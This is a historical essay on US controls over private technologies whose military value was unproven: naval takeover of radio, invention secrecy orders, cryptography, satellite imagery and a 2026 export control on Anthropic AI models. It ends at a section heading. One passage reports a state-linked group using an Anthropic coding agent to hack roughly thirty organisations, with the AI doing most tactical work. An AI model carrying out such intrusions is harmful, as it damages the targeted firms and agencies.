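# State control of private technologies before their military value was proven: radio, atomic energy, cryptography, satellite imagery and AI

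## What does it mean to control a technology before its military value is proven?

Governments have often restricted technologies developed by private inventors and firms because officials expected them to matter in war. In the United States the practice dates from the First World War, when the Navy took over commercial radio stations and Congress first allowed the Patent Office to keep inventions secret. It later extended to atomic physics, encryption, commercial satellite imagery and, in June 2026, artificial intelligence. Some of these technologies had already been used in war when officials restricted them, but in at least one case nobody yet knew whether the physics would work.

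In April 1919 two US naval officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, asked the directors of General Electric not to sell radio transmitters to the British Marconi company. General Electric had built the Alexanderson alternator, a machine that generated radio waves powerful enough to cross an ocean, and Marconi had offered just over $3 million for 24 complete transmitters. The officers relied on persuasion. Howeth (1963), a retired navy captain, writes in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that Bullard argued the sale would give Britain a monopoly of world communications, appealed to the directors' patriotism and told them of President Wilson's interest. The directors voted to end the talks with Marconi.

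Anticipatory control is state restriction of a private technology because of its expected military value, before anyone has shown that value. The definition covers a law that claims nuclear ideas from a private chemist's notebook. It excludes the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because the government ran the work from the start. A polite request also counts if the state's power stands behind it, though deciding when it does takes some judgement. General Electric was free to refuse Bullard, but it also wanted to stay on good terms with the government, so his request was at least close to anticipatory control.

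Nearly all these technologies are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, uses the term for items that have civil uses and can also be used by militaries, by terrorists or in weapons of mass destruction. The label means that an army could use a technology, but not how much the army would gain from it. A radio transmitter and a bicycle courier, for example, can both carry either share prices or military orders.

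American law has been inconsistent about how much evidence of military value officials need before they can control a technology. The Export Control Act of 1949 required the government to stop exports that might assist the "economic or military potential" of communist countries, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). That wording gives officials a lot of room to act on uses they only anticipate. Yet *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information* (1984), by Justice Department lawyers Cinquegrana and Shepherd, found no general government power to control privately developed information that appeared to have no practical military or industrial value. The main export rules covered "development information", such as designs and specifications for making a product, but not basic research, which the Atomic Energy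 Act did cover.

Cinquegrana and Shepherd also recognised that information with no apparent use today may be the basis of a breakthrough in a few years. This is the best argument for early control, since nobody can withdraw an idea once it is in print. But they said that controlling everything of uncertain value would be nearly impossible, and noted other experts' worry that broad controls would slow American science. Since 2018 the law has moved further towards early control. The Export Control Reform Act of that year set up a process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies", and BIS's wording for foundational technologies extends to a "present or potential application".

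### What exactly is unproven

People who argue about early control often mean different things by "unproven". They may be referring to the scientific principle, the usefulness of a particular private device, or the foreign threat.

The principle is unproven when nobody knows whether the effect exists or whether anyone can harness it. Control this early is rare. The standard example is the period between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes scientists who recognised that a bomb was theoretically possible and tried in various ways to control or prevent its development. In 1936, before fission was discovered, the British Admiralty agreed to the physicist Leo Szilard's request to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret.

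Far more often the principle is old, and the doubt is whether a particular machine, program or patent would give an armed force anything it lacked. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking service, obtained a secrecy order against a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and the government later lifted it. Ciphers were already known to matter in war, but it was uncertain whether Davida's did.

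Another consideration is the threat, meaning whether a foreign power would obtain the technology, use it to do harm, and be unable to get it elsewhere. In 1919 the feared power was Britain, which had just fought alongside the United States.

Evidence on one of these points does little to settle the others, which both officials and their critics tend to forget. Officials reason that a piece of encryption software must be dangerous because codes win wars, while critics reason that it can't be because it protects credit cards. Neither argument addresses what that particular software adds militarily.

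### The levers

Governments have used seven main levers. Here they are in rough order of legal force, starting with the mildest:

1. A request leaves the owner legally free to refuse. From 1980 academic cryptographers sent papers to the NSA for review before publication on this footing.
2. A purchase gives the state the technology, or the sole use of it, on commercial terms. The owner is paid and other customers go without.
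3. A licence condition lets a private firm operate, but on terms that reserve some power to the state. Shutter control, the US government's power to order a licensed satellite company to stop taking or selling pictures of a place for a time, is of this type.
4. An export control bars transfers to foreigners without a government licence and leaves the home market open. The rules can also treat a conversation inside the country as an export, if the speaker knows that the information will go abroad.
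5. A secrecy order stops a patent from issuing and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention, at home as well as abroad.
6. Classification by statute makes a whole category of information secret without any decision about the particular item. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did this for Restricted Data, its category of protected nuclear information, whoever produced it. Hence the phrase "born secret".
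7. Seizure or ownership takes the technology itself out of private hands.

The ranking is by legal compulsion, which does not always match practical effect. Bullard's request ended a multimillion-dollar sale within two days. The export control of June 2026 targeted only foreigners, but the AI developer Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off the two affected models for everybody (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

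### The cases

| What was in private hands | What people already knew of its military use | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| 1917: commercial radio stations in the United States | The Russian and Japanese fleets had both used radio in the war of 1904–05 | The Navy took the stations over; the government returned them on 1 March 1920 |
| 1919: General Electric's long-distance transmitter | Radio had spread Wilson's Fourteen Points abroad and helped to arrange the armistice | Naval officers asked the company not to sell to Marconi |
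| 1936, Britain: Szilard's chain-reaction patent | Nothing; fission was still undiscovered | The Admiralty kept the patent secret, as Szilard wished |
| 1946: nuclear research outside the government | Atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Congress made data on weapons and their materials secret, whoever produced them |
| 1951: patent applications in any field | It varied with the invention | Congress renewed the wartime power to issue secrecy orders, which then lasted through peacetime |
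| 1970s to 1990s: ciphers from universities and software firms | Armies and diplomats had relied on codes for centuries | The government licensed most encryption exports as it did weapons |
| 1994: plans to sell detailed satellite pictures | Aircraft had photographed trenches in 1914–18, and US spy satellites had photographed the Soviet Union since 1960 | The government licensed the companies and kept shutter control |
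| 2026: Anthropic's AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A state-sponsored group had used an Anthropic coding agent to hack private firms and government bodies | The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use the models |

The middle column only partly supports the premise that control came before proven military value. Szilard's patent is the only entry for which the military value of the entire field was still a guess. Radio, codes and overhead photography had all been used in war before the controls in question, and the military value of atomic energy was clear by 1946. In cryptography, the state had been the leading user all along, and private users came later. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the most advanced techniques were classified until the 1970s and served mainly military,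 diplomatic and intelligence purposes.

The case of AI is mixed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to China had used the company's AI agent against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. This was evidence that such models could help a hostile state, but it was less clear from the outside what the newer models would add. The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

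Most of what is called anticipatory control extends state power from a proven military technology to a private version of uncertain importance. In most cases, officials knew what the technology had done in government hands and assumed that a private copy would do the same for a rival. This weakens both the common criticism that they panicked over fantasies and the common defence that they showed unusual foresight.

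### How to judge them

The obvious test of a control is whether its security benefits exceed its costs, which the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (2023) classes as economic, technological or political. Applying this test requires identifying what the control prevented a rival from doing, or delayed. Neither an official's sincere belief that the control helped nor the absence of a disaster is enough to show that it did.

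What control means in practice depends largely on foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get an equivalent from suppliers outside the controlling state. Congress first recommended in 1969 that licensing officials take this into account. The current federal test in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, has four parts. The item must be available in fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and of comparable quality. For a controlled country, "sufficient" means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would make no significant contribution. Even if an item meets all four criteria, the President may keep the control for national security reasons, but must then pursue negotiations with the governments of the supplying countries. Encryption products that moved off the munitions list, the US list of items licensed for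 export like weapons, are exempt from mandatory review under this test.

Foreign availability also changes over time, partly in response to the control itself, so a control can pass the test when it begins and fail it ten years later. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it afterward. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial drove Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own satellite navigation systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

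At least some of the harm to invention and trade is visible in lost sales, abandoned research and firms that moved abroad. The evidence can point both ways within one field. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in a 1982 review that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually harm American security. In 1996, the National Research Council found that the voluntary review of cryptography papers had led to few requests for changes and had no apparent long-term chilling effect. Voluntary review, the mildest form of control, may simply have done little harm. The Export Control Reform Act, as reproduced by FindLaw, now requires officials to consider how controls on an emerging technology would affect its development in the United States.

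Totals can obscure who bore the burden of controls. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found invention secrecy "heavily weighted against private inventors" outside the defence world. A defence contractor under a secrecy order could still sell to the government, but an outside inventor often had no customer left. In 2026 much of the burden fell on businesses in allied countries, which lost access to the AI models without warning and had no contractual remedy.

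How a control ended also matters, because a restriction that made sense in an emergency can outlive it. Anthropic's more widely used model was available to foreign users again 19 days after the directive. Secrecy orders in force during the Korean War emergency could stand without review until March 1979, because nobody had formally ended the emergency that President Truman declared in 1950.

### Why the verdicts stay uncertain

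The effect of early controls is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Woodward and Rogoyski state flatly that the encryption controls of the 1990s failed, because the knowledge spread anyway and Washington had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. A defender can answer that the controls were meant to delay the spread, and that several extra years of readable foreign messages were worth having. Comparing countries that treated the same technology differently helps a little, but those countries also had different enemies and industries.

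The security gains are often secret too, which can lead outsiders to overestimate or underestimate them. When the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher based on IBM's work, in 1977, outsiders suspected that the NSA had weakened it. They had reason to worry about the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, which had shrunk from 128 binary digits to 56. But the National Research Council notes that other changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened the cipher against a form of attack that was not widely known at the time, so critics in 1977 could not have given the agency credit for them. With AI, even the rules can be hard for outsiders to see. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which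 models it covered.

The well-known cases are also a poor sample. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every dual-use technology that materially alters state power, and that AI will go the same way. This may be true, but the list of examples can't establish it. People tend to recognise a technology as one that altered state power partly because states fought over it, so cases that would count against the rule are left off the list. The famous controls are also the ones that provoked lawsuits or hearings, while controls that succeeded or caused injustice without public dispute left little record. The Pentagon's Armed Services Patent Advisory Board alone requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders over 40 years, and hardly any of those inventions has a published history.

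## Why did the US Navy take over radio, and why did it not keep it?

Around 1900, wireless telegraphs sent Morse code using sparks. Each press of the key made sparks jump a gap in an electric circuit, which produced radio waves that any receiver in range could pick up, so strangers could listen in. The range varied with the apparatus, the season and the weather. But in a 1904 letter that Howeth prints, the Navy's General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the Secretary, pointed out that a fleet had no substitute for wireless beyond the reach of signal flags, lamps and guns, while soldiers and weather observers could fall back on the telegraph or telephone. By then the Navy knew that radio had military value. It was less sure whether private stations on shore endangered the fleet, and whether it needed to own them.

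Navy officers complained most often about interference. Aitken (1985), in *The Continuous Wave*, a history of early American radio, explains that a spark transmitter gave off many frequencies at once, so one station could drown out others that were nominally using different wavelengths. By late 1903 private firms had built, begun or picked sites for 75 stations in the United States, and one was going up about a mile from the naval station at Key West. In 1906 interference near Boston forced the Navy to send messages by torpedo boat to President Theodore Roosevelt aboard the yacht *Mayflower*.

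The National Electric Signaling Company, which held the patents of the inventor Reginald Fessenden, replied that good equipment solved the problem. The company added that the government could seize radio stations in a war, just as it would seize cables, so it did not need to control them in peacetime.

Marconi's commercial policy also made enemies. The British-controlled group leased its sets, and its shore stations refused messages from ships that carried other companies' equipment. In 1902 its Nantucket station refused a message of thanks from Prince Henry of Prussia, the Kaiser's brother, to President Roosevelt because the prince's liner had German equipment. Germany then called an international conference, which met in Berlin in 1903.

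### Two answers in 1904

Britain's delegates in Berlin had orders to be reserved, since their government had little legal power over wireless. Parliament gave it that power a year later with the Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904, which forbade anyone to set up or operate a wireless station in the United Kingdom without a licence from the Postmaster General, the minister who ran the Post Office. The Act put every transmitter and receiver under state control but left Marconi in business. When war came in August 1914, the government took over the company's high-power stations, including those at Carnarvon and Towyn in Wales, according to InfoAge's *Marconi Eras*.

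President Theodore Roosevelt appointed an Inter-Departmental Board of five, three of them naval officers. Its report, *Wireless Telegraphy* (1905), recommended that the Navy run a complete chain of coastal stations for the whole government and that the Weather Bureau hand over its coastal equipment. It also recommended that the Department of Commerce and Labor license private stations, under rules that protected naval stations from interference. The board chose a civilian department partly to keep monopolies from controlling wireless.

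Roosevelt approved the report on 29 July 1904 and ordered the departments to carry it out, and the Navy built its chain. But licensing private stations required an act of Congress, and a bill that officials drafted in 1905 was never enacted. The Marconi and Fessenden companies fought it, and the war between Russia and Japan had postponed the next international conference. The Navy's ambitions were still modest, and its General Board thought it unwise for a military branch to control an industry with growing commercial use.

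Congress finally passed the Radio Act in 1912. It required private stations to hold a licence, but the Attorney General ruled that the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse one to an eligible applicant. The House also struck out a clause that would have limited operators' jobs to American citizens, calling it "a purely military feature of slight importance". The provision that mattered later allowed the President, in time of "war or public peril or disaster", to close any station, remove its apparatus or let the government use it, with fair compensation to the owner.

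Wilson stretched his authority well before the United States entered the war. On 5 August 1914 he banned unneutral messages from American stations and told the Navy to enforce the ban. White's *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)* describes how the Navy shut Marconi's station at Siasconset, on Nantucket, for three and a half months after a dispute over a message from a British cruiser. The Navy also took over two German-built stations, at Tuckerton in New Jersey and Sayville on Long Island.

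As early as 1913, officers warned that the Sayville station could be used to listen to the American fleet, but they were told that no law allowed censorship in peacetime. After the war in Europe began, they feared it would be used to tell Berlin which ships were leaving New York. The Navy put its own people in charge of the station in July 1915 and kept the commercial service to Germany running. The service earned almost $1 million in 1916.

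### The takeover of April 1917

The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, and the next day the Navy took control of all private stations that the Army did not already hold. According to Aitken, there were 67 private coastal stations, most of them Marconi's. The Navy closed 28 as redundant and absorbed the rest into its own network of 49. It had another reason to take over the big transoceanic stations. According to a later account in the magazine Radio Broadcast, officials took seriously the danger that submarines would cut the Atlantic cables.

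Amateurs had to stop using receivers as well as transmitters. *History of Radio to 1926* (Archer, 1938) quotes a Navy notice telling owners to disconnect, seal and store every piece of equipment or risk confiscation. In Buffalo, New York, sheriff's deputies and local police had closed more than three hundred amateur stations by mid-April, according to *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history of amateur radio. But the military wanted the amateurs themselves. By December 1917 nearly five thousand students were training at the Navy's radio schools at Harvard and at Mare Island in California, and instructors found that former amateurs did better than the other students.

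### Patents

Building radio sets was harder than closing stations because the Navy needed more than 10,000 sets, and the patents on a modern set belonged to rival firms that were suing each other. The worst deadlock was over the three-element vacuum tube, which could detect, amplify and generate radio signals. In September 1916 a court found that the inventor Lee de Forest's tube infringed a Marconi patent. Marconi could not use de Forest's improvement either, so, as Howeth notes, neither side could legally make the tube without the other's consent.

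For a time, suppliers believed the government shielded them from patent suits. Marconi had sued a manufacturer, Emil Simon, for selling infringing sets to the Navy, and the lower courts ruled that a patent owner in such a case could claim damages only from the United States. The Supreme Court reversed them on 4 March 1918, leaving the suppliers liable, and they threatened to stop production. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting Secretary of the Navy, wrote to de Forest's company on 29 March accepting responsibility for patent claims, and sent Marconi a similar letter in April. Congress put the arrangement into law on 1 July, so that a patent owner's only remedy in such cases was to sue the government in the Court of Claims for reasonable compensation.

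The government overrode the patent owners' right to exclude others and promised to pay them later. People call this a patent pool, but the owners had not agreed to share anything. The bill was fairly small. In 1921 a government board that had reviewed 1,400 contracts for about $40.4 million of apparatus recommended awards of about $2.87 million, or 7 per cent. Marconi, which had first listed 350 infringed patents and then cut the list to four, was to get the largest share, $1.25 million. Congress declined to pay on the board's recommendation alone, so the owners had to go to court, where the government eventually settled nearly all the claims.

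### The purchases of 1918

The Navy's wartime powers would lapse when the war ended, but it could keep any patents and stations it owned. On 15 May 1918 it bought those of the Federal Telegraph Company, a Californian firm, for $1.6 million. The Navy's long-distance network ran on Federal's arc transmitters, which used a continuous electric arc to produce a steady wave instead of the messy bursts of spark transmitters.

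The official reason was that British Marconi was about to buy the patents. According to Aitken, a naval officer, George Sweet, heard this from Marconi's lawyer in early April and hurried to Washington, and by the 16th Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, had a draft contract. But San Francisco newspapers had been reporting a Marconi deal since December, and Aitken doubts that the news surprised Sweet or that the crisis was as urgent as he claimed. Archer calls the circumstances of the sale suspicious, though he leaves open whether Federal had planted the rumour to attract a government offer. The threat was probably real, but the Navy heard about it from people who stood to gain from a sale.

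The second purchase was harder to justify as a war measure. Stanford Hooper, who ran the Navy's radio procurement, persuaded the Shipping Board, which managed the wartime merchant fleet, to buy the radio sets that its ships leased from Marconi. Howeth says Hooper's underlying aim in his dealings with the Board was to weaken Marconi and help Daniels move towards a government monopoly. Marconi would sell the ship sets only if the Navy also bought its coastal stations, which would be useless without them, and the Navy readily agreed. It paid $1.45 million for 330 ship installations and 45 coastal stations. The deal closed on 30 November 1918, nineteen days after the armistice, without authorisation from Congress.

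Marconi kept ownership of its high-power stations for overseas traffic. The New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918) reported that the Navy now owned all but sixteen of the country's other commercial shore stations.

### Daniels and the Alexander bill

Daniels had wanted the government to own the commercial stations since before the war. Around the start of 1917, Joshua Alexander, a Missouri congressman, introduced a bill that would have let the Navy compete for commercial traffic and buy any coastal station whose owner was willing to sell. Daniels asked the committee to go further and have the Navy buy every commercial station within two years. He complained of interference, duplication and poor discipline on the air, and insisted that the stations had to be in government hands "before the first hint of possible hostilities". Hearings had begun when the United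 States broke off relations with Germany and the bill was set aside. Once the Navy had taken over the stations, the bill was no longer urgent. Alexander introduced a second bill in November 1918.

The Navy had a respectable case for running radio. Its stations had kept a constant watch for distress calls before the war and handled commercial messages where private companies gave poor service. The General Board had argued in 1904 that unless the Navy ran the stations in peacetime, it would have no trained operators for them in wartime.

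Daniels also had the example of the cables. Britain had cut Germany's cables in 1914 and censored the traffic that passed through London, and American merchants complained that their messages arrived late or reached British competitors. A naval attaché who had served in Rio de Janeiro gave a Senate subcommittee specific instances. The British denied the charge, and Aitken thinks conclusive proof was probably hard to get, but the suspicion was widespread and plausible. American Marconi seemed to pose the same problem in radio, and when the Shipping Board asked it to swear that Americans owned most of its stock, it couldn't.

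In Aitken's view, American officials overrated British power. Arthur Balfour, the British Foreign Secretary, pointed out in Paris in 1919 that American companies owned or leased every transatlantic cable except one that Britain had captured from Germany. American Marconi had also come to run itself largely independently of its parent. Even if foreign ownership was the danger, a law against it would have been enough. Daniels needed another reason for the Navy to own the whole system, and his claim about hostilities was not strong, because the government had used the 1912 emergency clause to take over every station within a day of the declaration of war.

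The Marconi company led the opposition. At a meeting on the first bill in November 1916, its general manager, Edward Nally, had objected that the government would compete with private firms while fixing their rates, and that a single official could keep new kinds of apparatus off the air. He thought research would cure interference and that limiting the number of stations avoided the issue. In 1918 the National Wireless Association added that private individuals had made the great inventions, beginning with Guglielmo Marconi when he was barely out of his teens.

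The American Radio Relay League, the amateurs' main organisation, changed sides. Its president, Hiram Percy Maxim, surprised other amateur groups by supporting the first bill in January 1917, but in December 1918 he was one of the chief speakers against the second. By then the Navy had kept his members off the air for twenty months, and the new bill as introduced provided for experimental and training stations but did not mention amateurs. The Navy offered an amendment that appeased many of them, but the opposition had already organised.

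Members of Congress were angriest about the purchases. George Edmonds of Pennsylvania told Daniels that he had spent public money on the stations after the committee refused to approve buying them. William Greene of Massachusetts asked how a government monopoly fitted with the antitrust laws, and complained that the Navy would keep radio's opportunities for itself. The committee voted unanimously to table the bill on 16 January 1919.

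Howeth emphasizes the Republican victory in the November 1918 elections. But the new Congress had not yet taken office, and William Bankhead, an Alabama Democrat, made the motion to table, so party can't be the whole explanation. Aitken suspects that Daniels might have won control of the coastal stations if he had settled for those alone. His subordinates turned to the idea of a private company under American control, and General Electric founded one, the Radio Corporation of America, in October 1919. Daniels was still asking for a naval monopoly that July.

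In the same month Wilson approved the return of the stations to their owners, with effect from 1 March 1920. This applied to the stations the Navy had controlled but not bought, chiefly Marconi's high-power ones. White, in *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)*, writes that Congress ordered the purchased stations back as well, but Howeth, whose account is more detailed, writes that the government still owned most of the coastal ones. Congress allowed these coastal stations to carry private messages where commercial service was lacking, for two years at first and permanently from 1927. The Navy therefore lost its monopoly but kept a good part of the coastal network.

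### What the Navy's control did to radio

Long-distance radio improved quickly in these years, and naval money was a major reason. The Navy's first big order from Federal, in 1913, was for a 100-kilowatt arc. By the end of the war the company was supplying two 1,000-kilowatt arcs for a station near Bordeaux. General Electric's new 200-kilowatt alternator, at a Marconi station under naval control in New Brunswick, New Jersey, sent a signal strong enough for portable sets in France to pick up. As critics of the monopoly said, the inventions came from private laboratories, but the Navy's orders often made them worth developing. Much of this progress did not require a takeover, however. The arc contracts began four years before the general takeover of April 1917, and the Navy could have kept placing such orders with private firms in peacetime.

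The suspension of patent rights is a better argument for state control, because without it no single manufacturer could legally have built a modern receiver. Standard designs and guaranteed orders also helped, and according to the Navy, no ship was delayed for lack of radio equipment.

Navy control mostly hurt people outside the war contracts. De Forest had sold most of his tube rights to the telephone company AT&T but kept the right to supply amateurs, which was worth nothing while amateurs were off the air. Federal's chief engineer, Leonard Fuller, did not present his arc designs to other radio engineers until 1919, probably because naval officers treated them almost as official secrets. Marconi and Federal had formed a joint company in 1917 to link the United States with South America, but it stopped serious planning in 1918 after Daniels announced that the American end would have to be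 a government station. Amateurs got their licences back during 1919. Nobody knows what they would have invented while they were off the air, though the Navy's own schools had found them to be the best students.

The patent deadlock returned after the war. The inventor Edwin Armstrong told the Federal Trade Commission that nobody could make a workable radio set without using practically every invention then known, and the public could not buy vacuum tubes. On 3 January 1920 the Navy wrote to AT&T and General Electric urging them to reach an agreement, because ships with the new continuous-wave transmitters needed tubes to hear one another's distress calls reliably.

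## What happens to a private invention that the government orders kept secret?

During the First World War the United States let Navy suppliers use radio patents without the owners' consent. An Act of Congress of 6 October 1917 also allowed the Commissioner of Patents, in wartime, to order an invention kept secret and withhold the patent until the war ended.

Armed forces worry about patents because an inventor gets a temporary monopoly in return for publishing a description from which a skilled person could make the invention. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, a Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 about a paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months with hardly any loss of speed. He said he could give anyone a barrel of it and they would not soon manage to copy it, but a patent application was "a book which tells the complete story".

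### From wartime measure to permanent law

Congress revived the power on 1 July 1940, while the country was still at peace, and removed the requirement that it be at war. A year later it added penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and forbade inventors to file patents abroad without permission. The number of orders in force rose from 727 just after the attack on Pearl Harbor to 8,293 at the end of 1944. Gross (2022) estimates in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that orders covered roughly one in 25 patents filed during the war, in fields as different as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Any one of four reviewing agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. An official wrote in 1945 that the agencies' natural tendency was to "play it safe".

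The Patent Office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions. At a meeting that August, officials from several agencies had worried that a peacetime version of the programme would slow technical progress and lead inventors to hide their work.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent the government's power to order inventions kept secret. The temporary laws were about to lapse with the formal end of the Second World War, and the country was fighting in Korea. The Act limited each order to one year unless the agency that requested it asked for a renewal. It also let inventors appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and they no longer had to offer the invention to the government before claiming compensation. But the one-year limit did not apply during a national emergency, so orders could go unreviewed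 until 1979. A House committee complained that Congress had never explained why inventions should be kept secret in peacetime.

### One application, step by step

Suppose an inventor with no government ties applies for a patent on a new antenna. A Patent Office examiner with a security clearance checks the application against lists of sensitive technologies supplied by the defence agencies. If the examiner thinks that publication *might* harm national security, the office shows the application to the relevant agencies. If one of them concludes that publication *would* harm it, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order, even if the office points out that the invention is already in print.

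The patent office does not screen inventions in which the government has rights, because the agency concerned asks for a secrecy order itself. Atomic energy inventions also fall under separate patent rules in the Atomic Energy Act.

Most patent applications are not ordered secret. In fiscal year 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings when they arrived, so only 43 are likely to have surprised the applicant.

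The restrictions in a secrecy order depend on the applicant as well as the invention. According to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991), the mildest kind of order lets the owner use and disclose the invention in ordinary business, so long as nobody exports the information illegally. Defence contractors with classified material must handle it under security rules they have already accepted. Independent inventors with equally sensitive material usually have no such agreement and nowhere secure to store papers, so they must ask the Patent Office's permission for every further disclosure.

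Examiners keep assessing the application until they decide whether it deserves a patent. If it does, the office notifies the inventor that it would issue one if not for the order. There were 2,604 such notices outstanding in September 1979. The agency can renew the order every year, indefinitely.

An inventor who wilfully discloses an invention under a secrecy order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the Patent Office can treat the application as abandoned. Withdrawing the application does not lift the order, because the office holds that the order covers the subject matter as well as the application. As of 1980, the government had never prosecuted anyone under the criminal provision.

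Few inventors fight a secrecy order. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates about five petitions for removal a year. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce only after petitioning. Three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order had ended before the Secretary ruled. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a research organisation that tracks government secrecy, thought that private inventors might be able to challenge orders as prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. It knew of nobody who had tried.

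Agencies can also be slow to lift secrecy orders. Conductron, a Michigan company, made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. In June 1970 it complained that it could not tell most engineers in government or industry that the material existed. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until February 1975.

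### Proving the loss

The Act entitles an inventor to "just compensation" for damage that the order causes and for any government use of the invention. An inventor can apply once the Patent Office finds the invention patentable, and can sue if the agency's offer is too low. Losses are hard to prove because the inventor has to establish what the invention would have earned, but is not free to show it to customers. The Patent Office can permit disclosure to a named person, but it is hard to interest a buyer before getting permission to describe the invention. The defence agencies maintained that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only likely customer and did not use the invention.

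Inventors filed 29 claims for compensation with the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, about one for every thousand secrecy orders that the Pentagon's patent board requested. The department denied ten, settled three before litigation and five during it, and one went to Congress as a private bill. The other ten were still open. The largest settlements went to big companies. International Telephone and Telegraph got $1 million in 1961, plus yearly licence fees, for a radar invention kept secret from 1941 to 1945. General Electric settled a similar claim in 1977 for $400,000 and sold the government a licence for another $875,000. Both settlements also covered years of use after the orders ended, so they are a poor measure of compensation for secrecy alone. The inventors Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over a secrecy order in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000,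 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

Even a brief secrecy order can do lasting harm. David Pelton Moore, a patent attorney with dozens of inventions, had developed an explosive with a rubber binder. In 1955 he interested the United Mine Workers in paying for its production and applied for a patent. The government imposed a secrecy order in March 1956 that lasted just over a year and, by Moore's account, ended the union's interest. The Navy had tested a free sample years earlier. The classified report on the test had gone to 43 government laboratories and contractors, but not to Moore. He received a patent in 1964. In 1980, aged 102, he was waiting for judgment in a suit over the government's alleged use of the explosive.

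### How many orders, and on whom

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office data, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. That is more than the 6,149 in force in 1958. A less official source, the video *Your patent sucks*, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, from 125 to 356, and the Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of them. None applied to a "John Doe", the officials' term for a private inventor in whose work the government has no property interest. John Does received 21 new orders in 2020, 29 in 2021, one in 2022 and 25 in 2023, which makes 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, or about one in nine. The video gives 18 for fiscal 2025. The published table does not show how many of the 6,471 total orders cover private inventors. That total includes many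 old orders, because most are renewed year after year.

The typical secret invention today comes from a government laboratory or a contractor who expected secrecy, so the system is less oppressive than the total number of secrecy orders suggests. In most years, though, a few dozen outsiders receive orders they did not expect. They also have little way of predicting an order, since the government had not released its current criteria at the time of a review by the Federation of American Scientists (2018).

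### Two orders in 1978

The two best-known secrecy orders on outsiders came from the NSA and arrived around 21 April 1978, during its wider dispute with academic cryptographers. One went to George Davida, whose cipher device was meant to protect computers from intruders. A government grant from the National Science Foundation had supported his research. A foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin had applied for the patent in October 1977.

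Davida first heard of the order by telephone, and students waiting in his office overheard the call. He had to report everyone who had seen the work, but he had already put some of it in a grant proposal, and his department's secretary might have sent the technical report to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he was not the source of a leak. His chancellor wrote to the head of the National Science Foundation for help. Before a reply came, the Milwaukee Sentinel printed the story and the New York Times picked it up. On 15 June, eight weeks after the order, Davida received a single paragraph cancelling it.

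The other order covered the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler designed to keep telephone and radio conversations private. Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller had applied for a patent on it in October 1977. Nicolai accused the NSA of wanting to limit Americans' privacy because it had been bugging telephones for years. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980.

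Publicity preceded the reversal of both secrecy orders and very probably hastened it, but it may have worked mainly by getting senior officials to look at the orders. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, told the House committee that Davida's order was a well-meaning attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed, and that a middle-level employee could impose it. His staff had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat at all. Inman added, with some irritation, that the inventors' publicist had called the NSA on the same day as their lawyer, and that the fight had helped to sell the device.

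Inman also said that there would have been no order if Davida had published in an academic journal instead of seeking a patent. This is a good argument against the charge that the NSA censored scholarship, but it also shows a weakness in the Act as a security measure. Inventors may publish freely until they receive an order, so secrecy orders don't stop those who publish without applying for a patent.

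### Measuring the cost

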